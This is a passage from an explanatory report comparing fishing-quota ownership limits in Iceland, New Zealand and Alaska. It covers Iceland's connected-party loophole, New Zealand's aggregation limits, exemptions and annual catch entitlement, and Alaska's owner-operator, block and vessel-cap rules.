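The law adds all of another company's quota to an owner's total if it treats the two as connected, and otherwise adds none. If a company with 11% of the national quota buys 51% of a competitor with 6%, its legal total rises to 17% and it must sell. If it buys 49% instead, its legal total stays at 11%, even though it is entitled to almost half of the competitor's profits. Matís calls this a significant loophole and says many of the larger companies responded by buying stakes in each other.

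The loophole is wider in practice than the act's wording requires. The second kind of connection has no 50% threshold, and a shareholder with 40% may well control a company whose other shares are scattered. According to the notes to the 1998 bill, lawmakers wanted to cover every form of control that gives one party a decisive influence over another. The Directorate of Fisheries has not applied the rule that broadly, according to the Competition Authority's 2025 opinion. Its criteria are narrower than those in competition law, under which control can arise from contracts and economic ties as well as shares, so the two agencies could reach different answers about the same pair of companies. The Directorate also lacked the legal power to obtain all the information it needed, and both it and Iceland's National Audit Office had complained that it was hard to establish when two companies were connected.

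### Samherji and Síldarvinnslan

The best-known test of the rule involves the second- and third-largest holders. On 4 January 2023 the Directorate announced that no company exceeded 12% of the total value. Samherji Ísland had 7.27% and Síldarvinnslan had 6.87%. Together they had:

7.27% + 6.87% = 14.14%

If the Directorate had treated them as connected, they would have been 2.14 percentage points over the ceiling and would have had to shed quota equal to almost a third of Síldarvinnslan's holding. The announcement left out related parties because the Directorate was still working on them, so quota held in the names of subsidiaries would add to the 14.14%. Síldarvinnslan had just bought all of Vísir, another large fishing company, which had 3.55% of the national quota in 2019–20. The Competition Authority (Samkeppniseftirlitið) cleared the deal on 14 November 2022 in *Samruni Síldarvinnslunnar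 hf. og Vísis hf* (2022).

Samherji and its related parties held just over 48% of Síldarvinnslan, slightly short of a majority, according to a merger decision (Samkeppniseftirlitið, 2021). The owners of Gjögur, another fishing company, held just over 34%. Together they had more than 82%, but the rule on common owners would apply only if the same group also had a majority of Samherji. Síldarvinnslan's accounts list no shareholding above 30.06% at the end of 2023 or 2024, so Samherji's own stake was no larger than that at either date.

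The Competition Authority has repeatedly examined whether Samherji nevertheless controlled Síldarvinnslan, but it has never reached a conclusion. In its 2021 and 2022 decisions, it described considerable ownership, management and business ties among Síldarvinnslan, Samherji and Gjögur. It saw these ties as a possible sign of control, but it did not need to settle the question to decide either merger. In one investigation, it found significant cooperation in shipping, processing and sales, and noted that Samherji and Gjögur were both represented on Síldarvinnslan's board. It opened a separate case on whether the three companies had broken the ban on anti-competitive cooperation.

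In 2024, Síldarvinnslan agreed to buy half of Samherji's sales company, Ice Fresh Seafood. To judge the deal, the competition authority had to know whether the buyer and seller were really separate firms, and this was the closest it came to answering that question. In May it asked for internal documents, including communications between the companies' managers, and later extended the deadline to 7 June. On 3 June the companies cancelled the sale and withdrew their merger notice. That ended the investigation automatically (Samkeppniseftirlitið, *Lok rannsóknar á kaupum Síldarvinnslunnar hf. á helmingshlut í Ice Fresh Seafood*, 2024), and the authority made no finding on control.

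A second group had a similar outcome. In a merger case concerning Vinnslustöðin, Samkeppniseftirlitið (2023) noted that the merging companies and FISK Seafood would together control 12.33% of the quota. A senior manager of the cooperative that owns FISK Seafood sat on Vinnslustöðin's board. The authority took no formal position on whether that amounted to control, and left the question of the ceiling to the Directorate, which had no objection to the merger.

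Cooperation like this makes it hard to say how much cross-ownership the ceiling caused. Companies also buy into each other to share factories, shipping or sales offices, so some of these stakes might exist even without a ceiling. But the ceiling did give owners a reason to stop at 49%.

### Attempts to change the rule

In 2019 the government set up a committee to reconsider when companies should count as connected. The committee wanted to keep the majority test, but proposed that any company with more than 6% of the quota, or 2.5% in the small-boat system, should have to report its cross-ownership to the Directorate. *Icelandic groups given six years to restructure quota ownership* (Ramsden, 2020) reported that a government draft in early 2020 gave companies until the end of the 2025–26 fishing year to get their combined holdings under the limit. If that draft had become law, the deadline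 would have been 31 August 2026.

Another draft in 2021 was meant to define control more precisely. In February 2022 the fisheries minister, Svandís Svavarsdóttir, asked the Directorate to examine linked companies more closely and announced another bill, according to FiskerForum's *Focus on linked entities in Iceland's quota market* (2022). The September 2023 edition of the act still contained the majority test and the vague reference to "actual control".

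The most ambitious attempt, a 2025 bill, would have given "control" the same meaning as in competition law, defined family ties more clearly and given the Directorate better access to company records. If one fishing company owned 20% or more of another without controlling it, part of the second company's quota would also have counted towards the first company's ceiling.

Matís describes this as counting the companies' quota together from a 20% stake, but the Competition Authority's account of the bill makes clear that only a proportion would count. The difference decides what happens to Samherji. Suppose the proportion equalled the size of the stake. With the January 2023 figures and a 30.06% stake, Samherji's total would be:

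7.27% + 0.3006 × 6.87% = 9.34%

Even with the 48% stake of 2021, the total would be 10.57%. The pair would break the 12% ceiling only if about 69% or more of Síldarvinnslan's quota counted. So the 20% rule could have made minority stakes less attractive without forcing this pair to sell anything. The new definition of control would have mattered far more because it would have counted all of Síldarvinnslan's 6.87%, but only after an agency had made a final decision that Samherji was in control.

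The Competition Authority strongly supported both changes. It expected the 20% rule to discourage fishing companies from holding stakes in each other, which it believes helps competitors coordinate. But it objected to a provision that would have limited penalties for breaking the ceilings to serious or repeated breaches committed on purpose, because proving intent is difficult and competition law doesn't require it. The authority wanted the Directorate to be able to fine companies up to 10% of their turnover. It also wanted a review of the Directorate's daily fines, which cannot exceed one million krónur (roughly $7,300), an amount that a company with several per cent of Iceland's quota could pay for a long time.

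The ownership bill was before a parliamentary committee by March 2025, and its new definition of connected parties was to take effect on 1 January 2027. Parliament passed a separate law on fishing fees in 2025, but the ownership bill met substantial criticism and had not advanced by the time of Matís's latest update, so the old attribution rule remained in force.

The economist Þorvaldur Gylfason, who calls the big quota owners oligarchs, told NTB in August 2026 that they had taken over Icelandic politics and that no politician dared to change the system. NTB asked the owners of Brim and Samherji, among others, for comment and got no reply. Gylfason's claim is too strong, because ministers proposed changes to the attribution rule in 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2025. But none of those proposals had changed the rule by the time of Matís's update, and the share of the ten largest companies had meanwhile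 risen from 52% to 57.7%.

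## What happened in New Zealand, where quota ownership is capped but annual catch rights are not?

New Zealand's rule for who counts as one quota owner is much broader than Iceland's. It adds together the quota of relatives, business partners, a trust's trustees and beneficiaries, and directors or employees of the same company. But most of New Zealand's ownership limits are higher than Iceland's, and ministers can waive them. Since 2001 the limits have also not applied to annual catch entitlement (ACE), the tonnage a fisher needs to cover a year's catch.

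### Limits on owning quota

Under the 1986 rules, nobody could hold more than 20% of the quota for a stock in any one area. Some species, mostly deepwater ones, had a looser limit of 35% of the national quota. Rock lobster joined the system a few years later with a limit of 10% in each area. Lawmakers wanted to prevent monopolies. *Allocation, Trade and Holding of Quota* quotes a second aim from a 1996 parliamentary debate, "a diversity of ownership and an opportunity to enter the fishery".

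The *Fisheries Act 1996* nevertheless loosened most of the limits on quota ownership. The new limits took effect on 1 October 2001 and still applied in March 2026.

| Quota | Limit for one owner, 1986 rules | Limit since October 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed species, including hoki and orange roughy | 35% nationally | 45% nationally |
| Most other fish | 20% in each area | 35% nationally |
| Bluenose | 20% in each area | 20% nationally |
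| Pāua (abalone) | 20% in each area | 20% in each area |
| Spiny rock lobster | 10% in each area | 10% in each area |

For most inshore fish, the switch from area ownership caps to national ones probably mattered more than the rise in the cap from 20% to 35%. Suppose a species has a catch limit of 1,000 tonnes, of which boats may take 300 tonnes in one area. Under the 1986 rules, a company could hold quota for only 60 of those 300 tonnes. Now it can hold quota for up to 350 tonnes nationally, which can include all 300 tonnes in that area.

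Even the national limits allow very concentrated ownership. Under a 45% limit, three owners could hold the entire quota for a species, with an HHI of up to 4,150. Iceland's 12% limit on cod allows an HHI of at most 1,168.

Until 2001 the limits also covered quota that a company rented. In August 2000 the fisheries minister gave two companies permission to exceed the 10% limit for rock lobster around the Chatham Islands, east of the mainland. *Fisheries Notices* (2000), published in the government's official journal, the New Zealand Gazette, allowed Chatham Quota Owner to hold up to 22.15% and Chatham Island Packing Co to hold up to 22.62% "by lease only". Fourteen months later, the packing company could have bought the same share of a year's lobster catch as ACE without permission, because the new limits applied only to quota shares.

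In New Zealand, the Crown takes any quota above the ownership limit without compensation, starting with the most recent purchase, whereas in Iceland an owner over the ceiling gets six months to sell. The New Zealand owner has 60 working days to challenge this in the High Court, and a minister cannot approve the excess afterwards. The exception is a company that receives more than the limit in the first allocation, when a species enters the system. It may keep the excess but may not buy more without consent.

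### A transfer of quota to Māori

Some of New Zealand's quota changed owners because of legal claims rather than trade. Māori had rights under the Treaty of Waitangi, which the British Crown and Māori chiefs signed in 1840, but the government designed the quota system without effectively consulting them and had already excluded many part-time Māori fishers. In 1987 Māori won court injunctions that stopped the government from bringing more species into the system.

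Parliament first responded by creating a commission to help Māori enter the fishing business. New Zealand Parliament's *Maori Fisheries Act 1989* (1989) gave the commission quota and money from the Crown and required it to pass at least half of it to a new company, Aotearoa Fisheries. Under a larger agreement in September 1992, Māori would form a joint venture with Brierley Investments to buy Sealord, a major fishing company, according to the preamble to New Zealand Parliament's *Treaty of Waitangi (Fisheries Claims) Settlement Act 1992* (1992). The settlement also gave Māori 20% of the quota for any species that later entered the system.

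The purchase conflicted with the ownership limits because the commission, Sealord and Brierley together held far more quota than one owner was allowed. The New Zealand Gazette's *Agriculture and Fisheries Notices* (1992) record that the fisheries minister exempted them as a single consortium on 23 December 1992, three months after the agreement. The Gazette's *Fisheries and Agriculture Regulations* list the consortium's limits as 47% of hoki, 45% each of hake, ling, orange roughy and oreo dory, and 41% of squid, against an ordinary limit of 35% for these species. For rock lobster, the consortium could hold up to 31% in one area, against an ordinary limit of 10%.

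The exemption was to last five years. In 1997 the New Zealand Gazette's *Fisheries Notices* set out another exemption for the same consortium. Parliament dealt with the problem more permanently in 2004, when it allowed tribes to own settlement quota on top of the ordinary limits.

Trade was very unlikely to have produced the same result as the settlement. Quota goes to whoever will pay the most, and the excluded fishers had received no free quota to sell or borrow against. Trading also reduced the number of owners, while the settlement eventually distributed quota to 57 tribal organisations.

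The settlement created some large holders too. By 2015 two companies belonging to the Ngāi Tahu tribe had 29% of the lobster quota in Otago. The two companies would count as one owner in an HHI, as a family firm would, although they hold the quota for a whole tribe. And because the shares went to tribal organisations, the part-time fishers who had lost their livelihoods in the 1980s did not automatically get those livelihoods back. To fish commercially again, they would still need ACE from a tribal company or someone else.

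### Permission to exceed the limits

The consortium's exemption came with a national settlement, but ministers can also allow ordinary companies to exceed the cap. They must first consult interested groups and consider whether other firms could buy the quota and how the purchase would affect other owners, fishers, processing and efficiency. The act does not limit how much quota they may approve.

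In 1999 the government let the directors of a scallop company hold up to 95% of the quota in the Northland scallop fishery, where the ordinary limit was 20%, according to the New Zealand Gazette's *Fisheries Notices* (1999). The Gazette's *Fisheries Notices* (2007) contain a more cautious consent, which let the shellfish company Westhaven exceed the limit for deepwater clams for five years.

Fiordland Lobster Company, the country's largest exporter of live rock lobster, gives the fullest account of why a company would want an exemption. By 2015 it owned 9.85%, 9.52% and 9.84% of the quota in three areas where the limit was 10%. The limits had clearly stopped it from buying more. In its *Application for consent to hold rock lobster quota* (2016), the company asked for permission to own up to 20% in each area, permanently and without conditions.

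Fiordland Lobster argued that many others had already received permission. The quota register listed 38 exemptions from the lobster limits, or 21 excluding duplicates for associated companies. The company said it needed to grow to compete with rivals including Ngāi Tahu, with 29% in one of the three areas, and Aotearoa Fisheries, with 13.52% in another. On this reasoning, each exemption strengthens the next applicant's case, and a limit can lose much of its force without any change in the law.

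Another argument was that the limit suited the lobster market badly. Sellers usually offered small parcels of quota, sometimes in a single phone call, and expected payment within two weeks, but a minister's consent took at least six months. Sellers had therefore stopped calling. Quota cost more than NZ$1 million a tonne, and if Fiordland Lobster couldn't bid, only one or two other companies could afford a large purchase. The company stood to gain from this argument, but trade in lobster quota had slowed. The company's figures for the southernmost area show that owners traded an average of 6.5% of the shares each year in 2002–05, but only 2.6% in 2012–15.

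Lawmakers had set low ownership limits for lobster, pāua and bluenose because they saw these as "nursery fisheries" where newcomers could start. Fiordland Lobster replied that lobster quota had become too expensive for newcomers to start without help from companies like itself. The New Zealand Sport Fishing Council (NZSFC), which represents recreational fishers, opposed the application because it believed permanent quota gave private interests unreasonable power over how the government managed fish stocks.

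The New Zealand Gazette's *Fisheries (Quota Aggregation Limit Exemption) Notice 2017* (2017) records that in September 2017 the minister allowed the company 15% of the quota in each area, with conditions. The conditions refer to "ACE support" for fishers, which can take two forms under the New Zealand Gazette's *Fisheries Regulations* (2017). The company could lend a fisher the full price of ACE from another owner, interest-free for at least nine months, or it could sell the fisher its own ACE and wait for payment until the fisher had caught the lobster and sold it to the company. Either would help a fisher with little cash, but the second also ties the fisher to one buyer.

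The fishing company Pelco received a more generous consent in 2025. It wanted to exceed the legal limits of 45% for blue mackerel and 35% for kahawai, a coastal fish popular with recreational fishers. The minister refused in August 2022 (Fisheries New Zealand, *Application by Pelco NZ Limited to hold quota over aggregation limits*, 2020). Pelco applied again, for 55.304% and 45.993% (Fisheries New Zealand's 2024 paper of the same title). NZSFC (2024) opposed that application too, defending the limits as a safeguard against monopolies.

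In September 2025 another minister, Shane Jones, approved both figures in full. According to the New Zealand Gazette's *Fisheries (Quota Aggregation Limit Exemption) Notice 2025* (2025), the only condition is that Pelco report within five years on whether the promised benefits arrived and on any other consequences. If Pelco uses the whole consent for blue mackerel, its share will add about 3,059 points to the HHI, enough by itself to make ownership highly concentrated under American merger guidelines.

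Jones also tried to change fisheries law more broadly through the *Fisheries Amendment Bill* (New Zealand Parliament, 2026), introduced in March. It was meant to make fisheries management more flexible, protect onboard camera footage and let fishers return some quota species to the sea. Conservationists and recreational fishers objected, and in June a parliamentary committee learned that the bill would not advance before the election (Greenpeace, *Jones fails to force through Fisheries Amendment Bill before election*, 2026). The ownership limits therefore stayed as they were. By October several parties were campaigning on fisheries, with promises about marine reserves, scallop dredging and bottom trawling (MacManus, *Why fisheries policy is such a hot issue this election*, 2026).

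### Who owns the quota, who fishes and who buys the fish

Quota ownership began to separate from fishing almost as soon as the quota system started. Within a year, 23% of the initial recipients had sold all their quota. Some sold to large companies and then leased quota back to keep fishing.

By the 2017–18 season, quota ownership and annual catch rights had diverged widely in the 18 inshore species studied by Stewart and colleagues. These species had the highest landed value, and the Ministry for Primary Industries, which runs the quota system, paid for the research. For the 15 finfish, they could also compare the number of quota owners with 1986, and found that it had fallen by an average of 54%, ranging from 15% for snapper to 70% for rig, a small shark. The fall would have been steeper without the new tribal owners.

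Even by the current American bands, quota ownership was no more than moderately concentrated for any of the 18 species. Catches were even less concentrated for most species, with an average of 193 active fishers for each finfish. But fishers must normally sell to a licensed fish receiver, usually a processing company, and for nine of the 18 species the HHI among receivers was above 1,800, which now counts as highly concentrated. For trevally it was 4,154, about the same as in a market with two or three buyers of equal size.

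On average across finfish species, the four largest receivers owned 38% of the quota, caught about 13% of the fish and bought about 64%. Without trevally, the only species they caught much of themselves, their average share of the catch falls below 10%.

| Species | Quota owners, 1986 | Quota owners, 2018 | Quota owned by the four largest buyers | Fish they caught | Fish they bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
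| Trevally | 452 | 172 | 54.9% | 53.5% | 86.9% |
| Elephant fish | 249 | 108 | 40.7% | 4.4% | 83.4% |
| Snapper | 243 | 207 | 46.3% | 24.5% | 72.1% |
| Red gurnard | 710 | 231 | 43.8% | 9.3% | 66.0% |
| Grey mullet | 173 | 126 | 9.8% | 0.0% | 51.0% |
| Blue cod | 560 | 248 | 22.5% | 0.3% | 27.1% |

The figures for grey mullet are the most surprising. The four companies caught none of it and owned less than a tenth of the quota, but they bought half the catch. Regulators would have learned little about these companies' importance to mullet fishers from a limit on quota ownership, however low. But the companies didn't necessarily control who caught the fish they bought, since some fishers own quota or get their ACE elsewhere.

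Large companies use independent fishers because the independents are good at inshore fishing. Sanford, a listed company, reported having 15 vessels, only four of them inshore, and 444 independent fishers who caught for it. A typical inshore fisher has one boat and a crew of two or three.

Deepwater fishing is much more concentrated. For important species such as hoki and orange roughy, four holders had over 80% of the quota, according to a 2011 study that Stewart and colleagues cite. Deepwater fishing requires larger boats that stay at sea longer, which favours big companies. The government also started the deepwater fishery with few owners. In 1983 it gave the first deepwater quotas only to companies, or groups of companies, that could show they were able to catch and process the fish. The current 45% limit does little to spread that quota, since two companies could legally own 90% of it.

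### Annual catch rights without a limit

A fish buyer gets ACE each year from the quota it owns, and it can buy more from owners who don't fish. The law limits the first source but not the second. A company with 35% of a species' quota could buy ACE for another 30% and have a say in who catches 65% of the fish. (A firm that owns few chips can similarly rent computing power from a cloud company.)

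Most fishers without quota get their ACE from the company that buys their catch. The two usually meet at the start of the season to plan which fish to target and which to avoid. The fisher then lands fish on the understanding that the company will supply ACE to cover them. Many of these relationships have lasted for decades, because the fisher can work without paying for quota and the company gets a skilled skipper. ACE is also cheap to transfer, and everyone can see who has some left over.

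The same arrangement makes it hard for newcomers to get in, because owners tend to supply fishers they already know. A shortage of ACE for bycatch, the fish caught while targeting something else, makes it harder still. Suppose a skipper has ACE for 50 tonnes of gurnard and 2 tonnes of elephant fish, and catches a tonne of elephant fish with every ten tonnes of gurnard. The elephant fish ACE runs out after 20 tonnes of gurnard.

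The skipper can continue, but must pay the deemed-value fee for each further tonne of elephant fish. Suppose the skipper earns $1,000 a tonne on gurnard, and every ten tonnes come with one tonne of elephant fish, on which the fee exceeds the sale price by $4,000. The skipper then keeps $6,000 of the $10,000 earned on ten more tonnes of gurnard. If a growing overrun raises the $4,000 to $10,000, nothing is left, and the skipper has no reason to use the other 30 tonnes of gurnard ACE. A company that has the remaining elephant fish ACE can therefore decide whether this skipper keeps fishing for gurnard, even if it owns no gurnard quota. Stewart and colleagues give elephant fish in one management area as a real case of such a shortage.

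A fisher who pays the fee can still lose the right to fish. For some stocks the act sets an over-fishing threshold, a percentage by which a fisher's catch may exceed the fisher's ACE. Anyone who reaches it may not take any fish in the stock's area until they get enough ACE or the fishing year ends, unless officials make an exception. The government also suspends the permit of a fisher who owes more than $1,000 in overdue deemed values.

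A supplier with spare annual catch entitlement (ACE) has considerable power over a fisher who needs it, and more if the supplier is also the only local buyer of fish. Stewart and colleagues concluded that neither concentrated buying nor control of ACE had become critical in the inshore fishery. But their species-wide figures could not rule out local monopolies, and they recommended further research on individual stocks.

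The law sets no maximum on how much ACE a buyer can collect, but it has set minimums. Under the 1996 act, lobster fishers needed at least 3 tonnes of ACE and pāua fishers at least 1 tonne, which made it harder to start small.

In the rock lobster fishery, an ownership limit can still matter even though annual rights have none. Fiordland Lobster could legally buy any amount of lobster ACE, but it said that owners rarely sold any outside their long-standing relationships. If another company bought a supplier's quota, it got the ACE too. Fiordland Lobster wanted to own more quota partly to keep its supply of lobster, which required the minister's consent.

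## What happened in Alaska, where quota was meant to stay with working owners?

New Zealand limits who may own quota but lets anyone with the annual entitlement catch the fish. The people who designed Alaska's halibut and sablefish system feared that this separation would create a class of absentee owners living on fish that others caught. They wrote an owner-operator rule, which requires the owner of a quota share to be on board while the crew fishes it. They also capped how much quota one person could hold and how much one boat could land. Ownership has stayed far more dispersed than in Iceland or New Zealand, but the owner-operator rule was less effective. By 2014 hired skippers were landing 40% of the halibut and 55% of the sablefish in the part of the fishery that the rule covers.

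The North Pacific Fishery Management Council, which drafts fishing rules for US waters off Alaska, chose individual fishing quotas in December 1991, and the first season under them was 1995. Before the quotas took effect, so many boats fished for halibut that in some areas the season had shrunk to a few short openings a year. Crews lost gear on the crowded grounds, and processors froze most of the fish because it all arrived at once. Seattle's halibut fleet wanted a limit on entry. Most of the Alaskan fleet opposed one because the Seattle boats had larger past catches and would probably get much of the free quota.

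The North Pacific Fishery Management Council set ten objectives for the new system, according to its *Twenty-Year Review of the Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota* (2016). It wanted to reduce excess fishing capacity and limit the concentration of ownership. It never said how much consolidation it would accept, so the review had no target to measure against. The system is now the largest of its kind in the United States, according to the council's web summary, *Halibut/Sablefish IFQ Program*.

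### The rules of 1995

The cap on owners is low, at about 1% of all quota for sablefish. If everyone kept to it, there would be at least a hundred owners and the HHI could not exceed 100 × 1² = 100, less than a tenth of the maximum under Iceland's cod ceiling. The Alaskan cap also counts quota that a person holds through a stake in a company, whereas Iceland mostly ignores minority stakes.

The council let people whose first free allotment exceeded the cap keep the excess but not buy more. Ten sablefish owners started above the cap for all areas, and one of them had about 4% of the quota, four times the cap. The number of owners above the caps has since fallen.

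The council first set the owner caps as percentages. It later replaced them with fixed numbers of quota units, for halibut in 1997 and for sablefish in 2002, so that nobody would exceed a cap just because the total number of units had changed. Iceland's ceiling on total value lacks this protection.

Several owners can put their quota on one boat and share the costs, so a cap on owners doesn't keep many boats working. The council therefore also capped what each vessel may land in a season, at 0.5% of the halibut limit and 1% of the sablefish limit. Southeast Alaska, where small boats dominate, has its own caps of 1% of the local limit for each species. Under these caps, it takes about 200 boats to catch all the halibut and about 100 to catch all the sablefish.

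The council expected that in a free market, small holdings would be combined into large ones that newcomers couldn't afford. To slow this, it issued small allotments as blocks, which an owner can sell only whole. Anyone whose initial allotment would have yielded less than 20,000 pounds (about nine tonnes) in 1994 received a block. An owner could hold two blocks in an area, or one block plus unblocked quota up to the cap.

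A halibut owner in Southeast Alaska with two blocks of 15,000 pounds each would have had to sell one to buy a third, even though 30,000 pounds was only a third of what one boat could land there in 1995. The council has loosened this rule several times. Since 2007 a halibut owner has been able to hold three blocks, and owners may merge very small blocks into larger ones.

Each quota share also belongs to a vessel class, based on the length of the boat its first recipient used. Halibut has one class for boats up to 35 feet, another for boats up to 60 feet, a third for longer boats and a fourth for boats that process their catch at sea. A sale does not change a share's class, so the owners of large boats could not buy up small-boat quota and fish it with those boats. The council expected most newcomers to start in the 35-foot class. Since 1996 it has let owners fish large-boat quota on smaller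 boats in most areas, but small-boat quota on larger boats only in a few western areas.

The owner-operator rule applies to catcher boats, which deliver their fish to plants on shore. It exempts boats that process at sea, whose quota was a very small part of the total and already belonged mostly to companies. Only individuals can buy catcher-boat quota, and they must either have worked at least 150 days in the crew of a US commercial fishing boat or have received free quota at the start. Owners could lease out up to 10% of their annual pounds until January 1998. Since then, they have been able to lease only in special cases such as illness, military service or a death in the family.

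The most important exception was for initial recipients. Individuals among them could hire someone else to fish their quota outside Southeast Alaska, because some had employed skippers before 1995 and the council wanted to let them continue. Companies that received free quota had to hire a skipper in every area. The council expected the exception to disappear as the initial recipients sold their quota, leaving a fleet in which every owner fished.

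### Fewer boats, but few owners near the caps

The fleet shrank fastest in the first season and kept shrinking almost every year afterwards.

| | Halibut | Sablefish |
|---|---|---|
| Active boats, average of 1992–94 | 3,350 | 962 |
| Active boats, 1995 | 2,060 | 615 |
| Active boats, 2014 | 920 | 315 |
| Hired skippers' share of the catcher-boat limit, 1995 | 13% | 13% |
| Hired skippers' share of the catcher-boat limit, 2014 | 40% | 55% |
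| Quota held by new entrants, 2015 | 56% | 53% |

Landing records show that more than a third of the boats in each fishery left in the first season, though the true drop was a little smaller because the records for 1992–94 tend to overcount boats by 5–10%. The council had spread the free quota so widely that many recipients had too little to be worth a trip, so they sold it or fished it from someone else's boat. The number of quota owners also fell sharply in the first few years and kept falling over the next two decades.

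The vessel classes preserved each class's share of the quota but did not stop boats from leaving the fleet. Between 1995 and 2014 the halibut fleet lost 60% of its boats under 35 feet, 51% of those between 35 and 60 feet, and 62% of those over 60 feet. The smallest boats fell from 38% of the fleet to 35%.

Very few owners or boats came close to the caps. The council's analysts counted those within 10% of each limit:

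| Cap | Owners or boats within 10% of it |
|---|---|
| Halibut per boat, all areas | 48 boats (5%) |
| Sablefish per boat, all areas | 20 boats (6%) |
| Halibut per boat, Southeast | 2% of boats |
| Sablefish per boat, Southeast | 21% of boats |
| Halibut per owner, Gulf of Alaska | under 1% of owners |
| Halibut per owner, Bering Sea and Aleutians | about 4% of owners |
| Sablefish per owner, all areas | 1.6% of owners |

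The boat figures are from 2014 and the owner figures are from 2015. In 2014 the halibut fleet was more than four times the minimum size allowed by the vessel cap, and the sablefish fleet was about three times the minimum. Something other than the caps was limiting growth for most people.

The analysts say the block rule may have stopped owners from growing before they got near a cap. In every area most owners had blocks, from 58% of sablefish owners in the central Gulf to 91% of halibut owners in Southeast Alaska. Blocks made up 35% to 71% of the halibut quota, depending on the area, but as little as 8% of the sablefish quota. Where 92% of the quota is unblocked, a buyer has plenty to choose from, so the explanation is more convincing for halibut than for sablefish. The analysts didn't model the fishery without these rules, and they couldn't say how much consolidation the rules had prevented.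 The blocks and vessel classes also made fishing less efficient, and economists have estimated the cost.

The vessel caps tightened as halibut grew scarcer. One boat could land about 295,000 pounds in 2003 but fewer than 80,000 in 2014, because the catch limit had fallen by almost three-quarters. Fishers told the council that some caps were hindering them. The government has since suspended the halibut vessel cap in the western areas for 2023–2027. Owners have the strongest reason to share boats when the catch is small, so suspending a cap in lean years removes it when the pressure to consolidate is greatest.

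### Owners who sent someone else

The exception for initial recipients was supposed to shrink, but it grew because the council had attached the right to hire a skipper to the person rather than to the quota they originally received. An initial recipient could buy more quota and hire a skipper to catch that too.

A deckhand who bought 20,000 pounds of halibut quota would have to be on board for every pound caught. An initial recipient who bought the same quota could stay at home, hire a skipper with a boat and take a share of the earnings. This made the quota worth more to initial recipients who were ageing or had other work. They also had another reason not to sell, because the right to hire a skipper ended when the quota passed to someone else. The analysts thought this probably raised quota prices and kept newcomers out. The system does not record how hired skippers and owners split the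 money, but the council recognised that some of these arrangements were effectively leases.

By 2015 new entrants held 53% of the sablefish quota and initial recipients held the other 47%. In 2014 hired skippers landed 55% of the catcher boats' sablefish. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the quota figures also include boats that process at sea, but they suggest that few of the remaining initial recipients were catching much of their own fish.

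The council tried for fifteen years to make sure that an owner who hired a skipper at least had a real stake in the boat. Owners found a way round each version of the rule:

- Some owners had only a token share of the boat, so in 1999 the council required a stake of at least 20%. It exempted people who had hired skippers before April 1997 and had not bought more quota since that September.
- Some claimed stakes through informal agreements that nobody could check, and from 2007 they had to produce government-issued documents.
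- Some bought a stake only for the length of a fishing trip. Since 2014 an owner must have held the 20% for twelve months before applying to use a hired skipper.

In 2002 the council let owners count a stake held through a company, calculated by multiplying the percentages. Someone who owns half of a company that owns 40% of a boat has exactly the required 20%. Iceland's 2025 bill would have counted minority stakes in a similar way.

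The stricter change of 2014 dealt with quota purchases. Since 1 December that year, hired skippers may no longer catch fish on catcher-boat quota that an initial recipient bought after 12 February 2010. The council chose that date because it was the day it had announced its interest in the problem, so owners gained little by rushing to buy while it drafted the rule. Companies lost the use of any catcher-boat quota they had bought since then, because a company can't stand on deck, and they may not buy more. (The ban exempts community quota entities, organisations that buy quota and lease it to residents of small coastal towns.)

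The rule still lets hired skippers fish some quota. If an owner merged newly bought quota into an older block before December 2014, a hired skipper may fish the whole block, because the government couldn't tell which pounds came from which purchase. More importantly, initial recipients can still hire skippers for everything they bought before 2010. The hired skippers' share of the catch had already been falling for several years by 2014, and the analysts expected the rest of the change to be slow.

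From 2007, owners who could not hire a skipper could still stay ashore by leasing out their annual pounds if their own medical condition or a close relative's kept them from fishing. The government refuses a lease to anyone who has had one for the same condition in two of the previous five years, but it does not limit how many leases an owner can have in total. An owner who had leased for two years because of a bad back could apply again because of a bad knee, and officials would have to decide whether that was the same condition. A few owners had used medical leases in all or nearly all of the years available.

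In 2015, all permitted leases of catcher-boat quota, including those by heirs and communities, covered only about 4.25% of the halibut limit and 2% of the sablefish limit. The analysts warned that medical leasing might increase now that the council had restricted hired skippers.

### Newcomers, crews and towns

The best evidence that the design worked is that new entrants held more than half of the quota by 2015. Their holdings were smaller on average than those of initial recipients but spread across the vessel classes in much the same way. New owners didn't have to come from established companies, since the rules kept most companies out. But the entry of new owners had generally slowed. Quota prices kept rising while catch limits fell, and some lenders asked for larger down payments or more collateral.

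More owners were also giving quota away, often to relatives. Owners told the analysts that capital gains tax was a big factor in these decisions. When buying more quota, a child who has inherited or been given some has a large advantage over a deckhand who has to borrow, much as initial recipients had in the 1990s.

In October 2025 the council asked its staff to study setting a minimum age for receiving quota, such as 12, 16 or 18. According to the North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *October 2025 Newsletter* (2025), it also wants to consider letting work on tenders, the boats that carry other boats' catch to port, count towards the 150 days at sea. Counting tender work could make it easier to qualify to buy quota, but it wouldn't lower the price.

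The analysts thought crews had probably lost several thousand jobs. Nobody had counted crew members before 1995, so they based the estimate on the drop in boat numbers, earlier research and a workshop with fishers in April 2016. The estimate is plausible, since the halibut fleet had about 2,400 fewer boats in 2014 than in 1992–94. At two crew members per boat, that alone would be nearly 5,000 jobs, although many of them lasted only for a few short openings a year. The remaining crew probably had safer work and higher, steadier seasonal earnings. Their share of the boat's revenue probably fell, partly because owners had quota loans to repay and partly because there were more deckhands than jobs.

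Results were mixed for fish processors. The long season let fishers sell halibut fresh, and the fresh share of production rose from 20% before quotas to an average of 48% between 1995 and 2014. That reduced the value of freezers built for the old rush. About 90% of the companies that had processed halibut before 1995 stopped, while 120 new ones entered in the first year. Fishers who could wait for a better price gained bargaining power, and processors told the analysts that their profit margins on halibut had essentially disappeared.

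The shift of quota south to Seattle that Alaskans had feared didn't happen. Alaska residents held 62% of the halibut quota at the start and 61% in 2015, and their share of sablefish quota rose from 40% to 42%. Within the state, though, quota and landings moved from remote villages to towns with an airport, partly because fresh halibut has to be shipped quickly.

The system still works much the same way. The 2026 halibut season runs from 26 March to 7 December, according to a notice to owners, *2026 Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Permits for the Halibut and Sablefish fishery* (2026).

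### Crab quota that owners can rent out

Ten years after the halibut quotas began, the same council brought in quotas for nine crab fisheries in the Bering Sea and around the Aleutian Islands, with the first season starting in August 2005. This time the owners of most quota could rent it out and stay ashore, and the fleet shrank much faster. About 250 boats fished for red king crab in Bristol Bay in 2004, and about 90 did in 2005. A buyback had already cut the number of people who qualified for quota, so leasing doesn't explain the whole fall.

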